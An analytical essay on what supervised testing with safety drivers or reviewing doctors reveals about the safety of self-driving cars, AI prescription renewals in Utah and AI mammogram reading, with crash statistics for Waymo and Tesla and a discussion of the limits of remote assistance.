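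In December Waymo recalled its cars to update their software. By then Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The passes continued after the update. The NTSB began investigating after new incidents in Austin in January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one more on 25 March, while children were boarding. Philip Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the problem.

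This failure is easier to catch with a safety driver aboard than the one in the Cruise crash. A driver knows the law, sees the bus and brakes if the car starts to pull away, and the takeover is logged with an obvious cause. Supervised testing could have revealed the failure if the car met enough school buses.

A supervised test may miss a serious fault in how a car handles school buses, because buses load for only a few hours on school days and the car may pass most of them correctly. Suppose a test car meets a loading bus once every 2,000 miles and illegally passes one in 50, which is one violation per 100,000 miles. It would have about a 60% chance of driving 50,000 supervised miles without a violation. At the same rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would commit about 40 violations a week. These rates are invented, but a real fault could likewise go unnoticed throughout a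 supervised test and become national news soon after, without any change in the software.

In one of the January incidents, a remote agent made a mistake that a safety driver would have hidden. The Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus and prompted the agent to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, according to the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. With a driver in the seat, the agent's answer would hardly have mattered, because the driver could see the stop arms.

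### The person behind an empty seat

Companies that remove the safety driver usually keep some staff on call. In February 2026 Markey asked seven of these companies what their on-call staff do, and nearly all replied that the staff provide remote assistance and cannot drive the vehicle. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the lorry company's remote specialists can suggest how to handle an unusual road closure but cannot control the steering, brakes or accelerator. If nobody answers a request, the lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

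Waymo's agents wait in a pool until a car sends a request, rather than watching the cars. They answer, usually within seconds, and return to the pool. Their tasks range from checking whether a passenger has left the car clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The automated driving system can reject their advice. Waymo has also built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but in February 2026 the company told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

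Tesla's letter describes a service that goes further. Its remote staff can give advice, change the car's path or nudge it forwards and backwards. As a last resort, they can also drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph.

Network delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a summary of the companies' replies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4 feet at 10 mph and 20 feet at 45 mph. A remote adviser can usually tolerate such a delay because the car is stationary or still driving itself. Waymo gives its median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines, where half its agents work.

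But advice can be as decisive as steering. All seven companies assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cites the school bus case as a reason to doubt it. The assurance is believable for some kinds of advice. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is riding into it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait. In the school bus case, however, the software asked for help when it could not determine whether the bus's signals were active, so it had little to check the answer against.

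Markey's office also wonders whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The licence explanation seems unlikely, since the NTSB places the agent in Novi, Michigan, and only Waymo's overseas staff hold foreign licences. A slow connection is possible, but the agent may instead have misread the scene.

Remote assistance also fails to replace the safety driver in a more basic way, because an agent in a pool depends on the software to detect that the car needs help. The Munich test van could not detect when it was beyond its own limits, so a remote team waiting for its requests would have received none.

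### How often do they step in?

The best public figures on remote assistance come from Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time, and the company confirmed to CNBC that a session began every four to five miles. Many sessions were quick confirmations, and in some the car solved the problem before anyone answered.

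None of the seven companies would give Markey a comparable figure. Tesla didn't answer the question in its published reply. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding its system's performance and treated the details as a trade secret, but said that requests per mile have fallen considerably and that its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that the companies' numbers aren't comparable and could mislead, much as others used to say about disengagements.

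Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars. If the agents never paused, each car could have had their attention for at most 2.3% of the time on average, or 84 seconds an hour. The share would be higher for cars on the road, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging. The 2.3% figure falls within Cruise's range of 2% to 4%, so the staffing figures alone can't show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did.

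These figures are even less informative about how often the cars request help. Seventy agents can provide 4,200 minutes of help in an hour, during which the fleet drives about 24,000 miles. If each answer takes a minute, the agents can handle at most about one request every 6 miles. If it takes ten seconds, they can handle about one a mile. The true rate is presumably well below either limit, since a company that wants quick answers has to keep some agents free.

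Waymo has a point that a request the car resolves by itself doesn't show that the car depends on help. A more useful number would be how often a car would have stayed stuck, or done something wrong, if nobody had answered. The company could estimate this by sometimes delaying the answer when the car has stopped somewhere harmless.

### Five Tesla crashes with a remote driver

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. In five of Tesla's reports, a remote driver was in control of the robotaxi when it hit something:

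| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A hidden tree stump beside a dead-end road | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV, while squeezing past a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster in an alley | about 1 mph |

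The first three crashes appear in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), and the last two in Lambert's *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (2026). Tesla coded only the last three as remote operation, so a search of that field alone would have missed the first two, which came to light when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions in May 2026. Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) adds that Tesla filed all five with its automated system marked as engaged, so anyone who simply counted crashes would blame the software for collisions that a person caused.

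Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that goes well doesn't produce a crash report. Remote drivers may have freed thousands of cars safely, or only a handful. We can't calculate a crash rate from the five crashes without knowing the total number of takeovers.

The crashes were minor. In four of the five, according to Motorhead, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the remote driver took over. The report on the other crash doesn't include the reason the car needed help. A safety driver would have taken the wheel at the dead-end road or the concrete mixer, and the supervised record might not have mentioned it. In more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Motorhead found no crash that happened while a remote person was driving, which fits those companies' statements that they don't use remote driving.

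Supervised testing partly caught this problem. The first two crashes happened while Tesla still had a safety monitor in the car, and in both cases the monitor asked for remote help. A company that makes its remote staff handle awkward situations during the supervised phase, even though someone in the car could do it faster, will learn something about how well they cope, but only one car at a time.

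### When every car calls at once

Suppose a company has 1,000 driverless cars and each needs one minute of help every two hours. That is 1,000 minutes of work every 120 minutes, enough to keep about 8 people busy. If the company puts 20 people on duty and the requests arrive independently, fewer than one request in 2,000 will have to wait. A manager might reasonably conclude from these figures that the team is too big.

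Now suppose an event makes 400 of the cars request help at the same moment. The 20 staff can answer 20 cars a minute, so the last car waits 20 minutes. Meanwhile, some of the waiting cars block junctions, so other cars get stuck and send requests too.

The problem gets worse if the cars need a new answer at every junction and the junctions are two minutes apart. The staff can still handle only 20 requests a minute, so each of the 400 cars gets one answer every 20 minutes. It spends two of those minutes driving, one getting help and 17 waiting. Doubling the staff would cut the wait to 7 minutes, and eliminating it would take about 133 people, or one for every three cars.

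On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that they should go. Waymo later wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog and that slow answers had added to the congestion. It suspended its service in the city.

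Walford puts the number of stalled Waymos at nearly 1,600. That would be more than half of the roughly 3,000 cars the company had in six cities two months later, so the figure may include repeat stops by the same car. If Waymo had 70 agents on duty that day too, and all could answer this kind of question, they would have needed about 23 minutes to handle 1,600 simultaneous requests at a minute each, or about 4 minutes at ten seconds each. The real requests were spread over hours, but some cars would have sent several, and the agents also had other cities to cover.

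A single car with a safety driver could have passed a test at a dead traffic light every time. It stops, sends its request to the remote staff, gets an answer within seconds and drives on. If the answer is slow, the safety driver takes the car across. The backlog arises only when hundreds of cars without drivers depend on the same small remote team, so a supervised test of one car can't reveal it, however long the test lasts. The company could test for it by sending the team a few hundred simulated requests at once.

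Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and would now adapt them to the size of its fleet. Fewer requests would shorten the queue the next time the traffic lights go out, but the cars would then cross more junctions without a person's confirmation. The 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence that the cars can do this safely than they seem, because in some of them a person had told the car to go.

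## What happened to crash rates when the driver was removed?

Blocking a street or passing a school bus rarely causes a crash, so a driverless fleet can do both and still crash less often than human drivers, as Waymo's seems to. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, which makes them the largest source of direct evidence on what a car does without a backup driver.

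### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo publishes its driverless crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. It counts every crash that fits the definition, regardless of who was at fault. The last column below is calculated from the published reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Implied crashes, Waymo against benchmark |
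| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 against 58 |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 against 1,024 |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 against 437 |

Waymo researchers published a peer-reviewed version of this comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles, and the company still uses the same methods. The result for serious injuries has changed little as the mileage has grown. It was 92% at 170 million miles (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*) and 94% at about 220 million (Quartz, 2026).

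These figures compare driverless cars with human drivers, so we can't use them to work out how much the safety driver used to contribute. But they do measure how often the car crashes without a safety driver (with remote staff available to help), which is what a company most needs to know before removing the driver.

Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to draw conclusions about deaths, but their figure assumed that nobody died during those miles. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

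### How good is the human benchmark?

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

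The choice of city makes more difference. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar everywhere, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because San Francisco's benchmark is 2.7 times as high.

One objection is that Waymo's cars have fewer people in them to injure, since they never have a driver and sometimes drive empty. Waymo answers this well by pointing out that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. A smaller problem is that Waymo counts an injury as serious only if the police report lists it as serious, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report. The count of 3 could be too low, though even 10 would be 83% below the benchmark.

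Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete, and Quartz reports that analysts note the cars are restricted to pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo says that it can't adjust for time of day and that none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. A separate comparison by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addresses this last point. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers of the newest cars.

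These are good reasons not to apply the 82% figure to a snowy city or a motorway. They probably don't reverse the result where Waymo already drives, because that would require the injury benchmark to be more than five times too high.

The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, but those in which one vehicle runs into the back of another are down only 48%. Rear-end crashes therefore make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, against a sixth of the benchmark's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares such shares for every company that reports to NHTSA, which it can do without mileage data. But although Waymo's rate of rear-end crashes is down by about half, someone who saw only the shares might conclude that its cars had a growing problem with them.

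### Two driverless fleets in San Francisco

For a comparison closer to before and after, we can look at San Francisco, where several companies tested with safety drivers before Waymo and Cruise went driverless. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, collected crashes and mileage within the city, excluding freeways:

| Fleet | Dates | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Which crashes count |
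| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, human drivers | 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | Those reported to Uber |
| Test cars with safety drivers, four companies | Dec 2019 to Nov 2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 | Damage, injury or death, reported to the California DMV |
| Waymo, driverless | Sept 2022 to Aug 2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 | Any severity, reported to NHTSA |
| Cruise, driverless | March 2022 to Aug 2023 | 727,000 | 44 | 60.5 | Any severity, reported to NHTSA or the state's Public Utilities Commission |

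The supervised cars crashed about as often as Uber's drivers. Waymo's driverless cars stayed near that rate, while Cruise's crashed almost four times as often. A prediction based on the supervised rate would have been about right for Waymo but far too low for Cruise.

The supervised row pools four companies, so Cruise's own rate may already have been higher than the pooled rate when its cars had backup drivers. The driverless rows also include lighter contacts, which could explain part of the increase at Cruise. But this can't easily explain why Waymo's rate was a quarter of Cruise's under much the same reporting threshold.

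Chen and Shladover included 26 supervised crashes in which the driver had taken over just before impact, reasoning that the automated system had caused the problem. Without those crashes, the supervised rate would have been 18% lower.

Even so, they consider the driverless samples too small for firm conclusions. Waymo had only 14 crashes, so its true driverless rate could have been anywhere from about half to one and a half times the supervised rate. The comparison with human drivers is equally uncertain. Two studies of human ride-hail drivers in the same city found 36 and 50 crashes per million miles, so Cruise was either four times worse than human drivers or about 20% worse, depending on which study is used.

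Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, counted only the crashes that the car caused. They blamed the car for 5 of the 21 driverless Waymo crashes they found in San Francisco up to February 2024. Their method extends the rule of three to records that contain crashes. After 5 crashes in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 10.5/n. Over 1.24 million miles, that bound is one at-fault crash every 118,000 miles, compared with their estimate of one every 31,000 for human ride-hail drivers. However, they judged fault from sparse crash reports, and their human figure assumes that drivers cause half of the crashes they are in.

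### Tesla takes out its monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and began carrying passengers without them on 22 January 2026. The change was gradual, and in August *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still reported only that the whole Austin fleet appeared to have made the switch.

Both records come from the crash reports Tesla sends to NHTSA. Motorhead, an analyst critical of the company, counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without them through September 2026. Of the 24, three happened each month from May to July, nine in August and six in September.

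Tesla's driverless mileage grew faster than its crashes, although Motorhead describes the increase in crashes as a surge. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the total was 380,000 miles in late July and passed a million by 3 September. By the end of September it was nearly 2 million. There were nine crashes in roughly the first 380,000 miles, or about 24 per million miles, and 15 in the next 1.6 million, or about 9 per million. Some of that fall may be chance, and late reports could still raise the September count, but the driverless crash rate doesn't seem to have risen.

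The monitored mileage is harder to establish. Tesla reported 250,000 miles in October 2025, by which time its cars had crashed four times, according to Electrek. Fortune (2026) reports about 700,000 paid miles through November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January, with 14 crashes. An increase from 250,000 to 700,000 in little more than a month would be very fast, so the two figures may not count the same miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) describes the 800,000 figure as an extrapolation that Tesla has not confirmed.

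On these figures, Tesla's cars crashed about once every 57,000 miles with monitors and once every 83,000 without.

Critics have compared the first figure with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Tesla must report any contact that causes damage, however slight. The 500,000 figure also seems to come from dividing all the miles driven in the United States by the number of crashes, although most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's national figures imply that the average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. By Electrek's count, Waymo had one crash every 98,600 miles, despite its low injury rate.

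### What "notable" leaves out

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, told investors on the company's July 2026 earnings call that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* also quotes him as saying that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary".

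The second claim doesn't fit Tesla's own reports. In May, a car controlled by a remote driver hit a tree stump in Houston, with no other road user involved. Tesla may not count crashes caused by remote drivers as incidents of the automated system, but a passenger would probably want to know about them.

The article doesn't define "notable". If it means a crash with a serious injury, 380,000 miles is far too few to learn much. If it means a crash with any injury, an average human driver would have about a 29% chance of covering that distance without one, using Waymo's benchmark for Austin. The word could also exclude minor crashes, blocked streets, traffic violations and rescues by remote staff. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a vendor's blog post, quotes an Austin police officer who confirmed that the cars had had no "major" crashes and no citations. This gives Tesla some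 support, but it's unclear what counts as "major".

The later record is better evidence for Tesla than the slogan was. Motorhead mentions only one driverless crash with an injury in nearly 2 million miles, compared with the six or seven expected at the Austin benchmark rate. If that count is complete, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Waymo weighted the benchmark towards the streets where its own cars drive, and Tesla's cars may have driven on quieter ones.

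### Comparing two small counts

Did removing the monitors change Tesla's crash rate? Start by assuming that it made no difference. Each crash is then as likely to happen in one mile as in any other, so the driverless period should have the same share of the crashes as of the miles:

driverless share = 2.0 million ÷ (2.0 million + 0.8 million) = 71%

There were 38 crashes in all, 14 with monitors by mid-January and 24 without. If the crash rate had stayed the same, we would expect 27 of the 38 to have happened without monitors. The chance of seeing 24 or fewer would be about 17%, so the difference could easily be luck.

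The driverless crash rate was 0.69 times the monitored rate, and the same method gives a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 1.4 for that ratio. The data are therefore consistent with a fall of about two-thirds, a rise of about 40%, or no change when the monitors were removed.

If the cars and roads had stayed the same, the top of that range would mean monitors had been preventing at most about 30% of crashes. This is possible because a monitor who can stop the car but not steer it has less control than a safety driver. But Tesla changed its software over those months, so the monitors may have been preventing many more crashes, with software improvements offsetting their removal.

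The result also depends on the monitored mileage. Motorhead's 19 monitored crashes are five more than Fortune's 14, presumably because of later reports and because some cars kept their monitors after mid-January. Nobody has published the mileage of those cars. If the 19 crashes happened over 1.6 million miles, the monitored and driverless crash rates were the same. If they happened over fewer miles, the monitored rate was higher.

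More driving would make a change in the crash rate easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, a company would need to drive enough miles both before and after removing the human backup to expect about 23 crashes in each period at the old rate. At Tesla's crash rate with a human monitor, that would take about 1.3 million miles in each period. For injury crashes at Waymo's rate, it would take about 34 million.

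### Supervised customers as evidence

Tesla has a far larger record from FSD (Supervised), the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars. In November 2025 it claimed that owners using the system in North America drove about 5 million miles between major collisions and 1.5 million between minor ones (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). A collision is major if an airbag or similar device goes off. The count includes crashes up to five seconds after the system was last active, so it still includes a crash if the driver takes over at the last moment (All Global News, *Tesla Safety Report*).

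Tesla considers its comparison of FSD with manually driven Teslas the most direct, because the cars and the data collection are the same. But owners decide when to use FSD. Suppose that people and FSD are equally safe, with 0.2 major crashes per million miles on easy roads and 2 on hard ones, and that 10% of driving is on hard roads. If owners switch FSD off well before every hard stretch, its rate will be 0.2, while people who do all their own driving will have a rate of 0.38. FSD would then look almost twice as safe as those drivers, even though the two are equally safe on the same roads.

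The comparison with the American average is also flawed because the average counts crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, including some that set off no airbag. Tesla has no national count of minor collisions either, so it estimates one by assuming that the national ratio of minor to major collisions is the same as in its own manually driven cars. Tesla acknowledges that these assumptions could make the average too high or too low.

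Even if the FSD crash figures are all correct, they describe a car with an owner watching it. If owners prevent 90% of the major collisions that FSD would otherwise have, the system alone would have one every 500,000 miles. If they prevent 99%, it would have one every 50,000. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers on city streets have a crash that deploys an airbag in their own car about once every 940,000 miles. So a supervised record that looks several times better than human driving could come from a system that drives much worse than humans on its own.

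In its *Article 39* dashboard, Tesla uses this record to ask for less supervision. It seeks exemptions from European rules, one of which would let FSD start motorway lane changes by itself and hold back some reminders to keep hands on the wheel. Tesla reports 99% fewer minor collisions during motorway lane changes than in manually driven cars with active safety features, and says driver monitoring gave a warning in only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes. The low warning rate is good evidence that drivers were usually watching, which helps explain why there were so few collisions, but the reminders may be part of the reason they watched. A trial that holds back the reminders for some drivers would test that directly.

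Under the request, a driver would still be in the car. Tesla has also promised to offer unsupervised FSD in customers' cars in 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

The supervised record may be getting worse. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbags deployed in Teslas using driver assistance from January to September 2026, up by well over 150% in a year. Active FSD subscriptions grew less, by 67% to 1.74 million, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (Su, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's results. Subscriptions are a poor measure of miles driven, and city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the total, but Motorhead finds that miles per collision have also fallen in Tesla's own reports. The cause could be harder roads, worse software or less attentive owners, and crash totals can't distinguish between them. *Tesla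 Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) notes that Tesla's federal crash records are partly redacted, so outsiders can't easily check individual cases.

### Why no before-and-after comparison is clean

Companies sensibly remove the driver first in the places where the car does best. Suppose a fleet drives half its miles on quiet streets, with 10 crashes per million miles, and half on busy ones, with 40, so its overall rate is 25. The company then removes the drivers on the quiet streets only, and the rate there rises to 20. Comparing the whole fleet before the change with the driverless cars afterward would show a fall from 25 to 20, even though removing the drivers doubled the crash rate on those streets.

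Comparing driverless cars with cars that still have drivers in the same month doesn't solve this. The cars with drivers are now all on busy streets, where the crash rate is 40, so the driverless cars look twice as safe.

The time of day can have the same effect. Chen and Shladover note that driverless cars in San Francisco did more of their driving at night than Uber did, when there was less traffic. Seasons matter too. Tesla's monitored miles in the early record ran from June to January, while most of its driverless miles came in August and September.

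The car may also change when the driver is removed. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*). Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab had eight crashes in about two months. Any Cybercab crashes in September belong to Tesla's driverless record, but the monitored record from 2025 comes from a different vehicle. Software changes are harder for outsiders to follow.

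Most of these problems make removal look safer than it was, but differences in reporting can make it look more dangerous. In 2019, Waymo's supervised cars around Phoenix had about 3 contacts per million miles. Electrek's later count of 1,267 crashes in 125 million driverless miles works out at about 10 per million. This difference is weak evidence that removing the driver raised the crash rate, because the later miles include San Francisco and Los Angeles, the software is different, and the 1,267 may include crashes with a safety driver aboard. Many of the contacts are also trivial. In 41% of the crashes Waymo now reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

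## Do medicine and aviation face the same problem?

When a doctor overrules an AI, its recommendation stays in the log and someone can check it later. A supervised trial in medicine can therefore reveal a good deal about the AI alone, if the trial is set up to do so. Aviation is more like driving, where nobody sees what the car would have done next once a safety driver takes over.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

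Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through a chatbot made by Doctronic. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

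The state and the company plan to reduce doctors' review in three phases, set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which they signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends the renewal itself and a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

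The state has since made the first phase longer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the state must still approve the move. In January, when the signed agreement still required only 250 patients in total, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported a similar rule as the company's own requirement.

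If doctors review 250 renewals in one group and find no serious errors, the AI's true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. A second Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, also has a first stage of 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, so finding no serious errors there would leave the same uncertainty.

Even within a group, some drugs are riskier than others. The agreement sorts its permitted drugs into nine classes, and the class for preventing blood clots contains both aspirin and apixaban, a much stronger blood thinner. If the state uses these classes as its groups and 200 of the 250 renewals are for aspirin, only 50 are for the other drugs in the class, and the upper bound for those drugs is nearly 6%.

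A given number of prescriptions also provides less evidence than the same number of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people come straight back for a second or third renewal. If the chatbot makes a mistake about a patient's kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong.

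### What the agreement rate measures

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second doctor then reviewed these cases and usually agreed with the AI, so at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor approved about 655 of them, the second approved another 43, and neither approved the remaining 22 or so.

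The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because only the cases the first doctor questioned got a second opinion. If second doctors disagreed with about two-thirds of those objections, they would probably have disagreed with some of the approvals too. A fairer test would send them a random sample of both questioned and approved cases. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, Utah officials said that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This standard is reasonable but easy to meet if the doctors often disagree with each other.

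These percentages aren't error rates, since a doctor who wants another blood test hasn't necessarily found a dangerous mistake. About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. The state has started an independent evaluation.

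Doctors can also agree with the AI when it is wrong. The doctor reviews a renewal the AI has already recommended, using information the AI collected. If the patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis, the AI and the doctor may both approve a drug that is no longer safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what the pharmacy database can leave out, including recent lab results, new kidney disease, pregnancy and notes from a hospital stay. Alan Smith, who heads the state medical board, says in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

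To find errors of this kind, someone has to learn what happened to the patients. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company.

Doctronic's application cited a study in which the AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases. But the cases were urgent-care telehealth visits, not renewals, and the company's own scientists wrote the study. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

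In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every refill. That is a good reason for continuing the first phase, but not for starting the second, in which the AI sends refills before a doctor has seen them. The American College of Physicians warned in a joint letter that agreement rates alone don't establish that the AI is safe to use independently. In its own memorandum in May, the state conceded that nobody could yet describe the safety of AI renewals with confidence, partly because patients choose whether to use the service.

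The state has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It has also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal. In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every refill, but Doctronic expected to fully automate the process soon. The agreement runs to October 2026, and the state must decide whether to extend it.

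Doctronic may also make the AI less cautious than the version that produced the 91% agreement rate. Doctors thought that 31% of the cases it passed to them, or almost 9% of all requests, didn't need a doctor. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. But another 19% of requests did need a doctor, and a less cautious AI might approve some of those too.

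The second phase could provide much better evidence, depending on how many renewals doctors check. If they review all 1,000 patients' renewals and find no serious errors, the upper bound falls to about 0.3%. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will instead sample 10% of cases, which conflicts with the agreement. Reviewing 100 would give a bound of about 3%, higher than after the first phase.

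### An AI that helps the radiologist and an AI that reads alone

There are good studies of both arrangements in breast screening, including a large Swedish study of each. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard screening or screening with AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, an AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the rest. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, in the standard group. It also cut the number of readings by 44%.

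That is strong evidence for giving radiologists this AI. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial counted a tumour as detected even if the AI gave it a low score and the radiologist spotted it. We therefore can't infer from the total how many cancers the AI would have found alone, just as we can't infer from a supervised crash count how often the car would crash alone.

Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested that directly in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI each read the scans of 55,581 women, and the radiologists made their initial assessments without seeing the AI's. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found:

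| Readers | Cancers found |
| --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

The AI alone missed 23 of the 269 cancers, and the two radiologists missed 19. The researchers could measure this without any woman relying on the AI alone, because they recorded its answer before the radiologists could influence it, and the radiologists still read every scan. A road test with a safety driver can't make the same comparison, because the car and the driver can't both steer at once.

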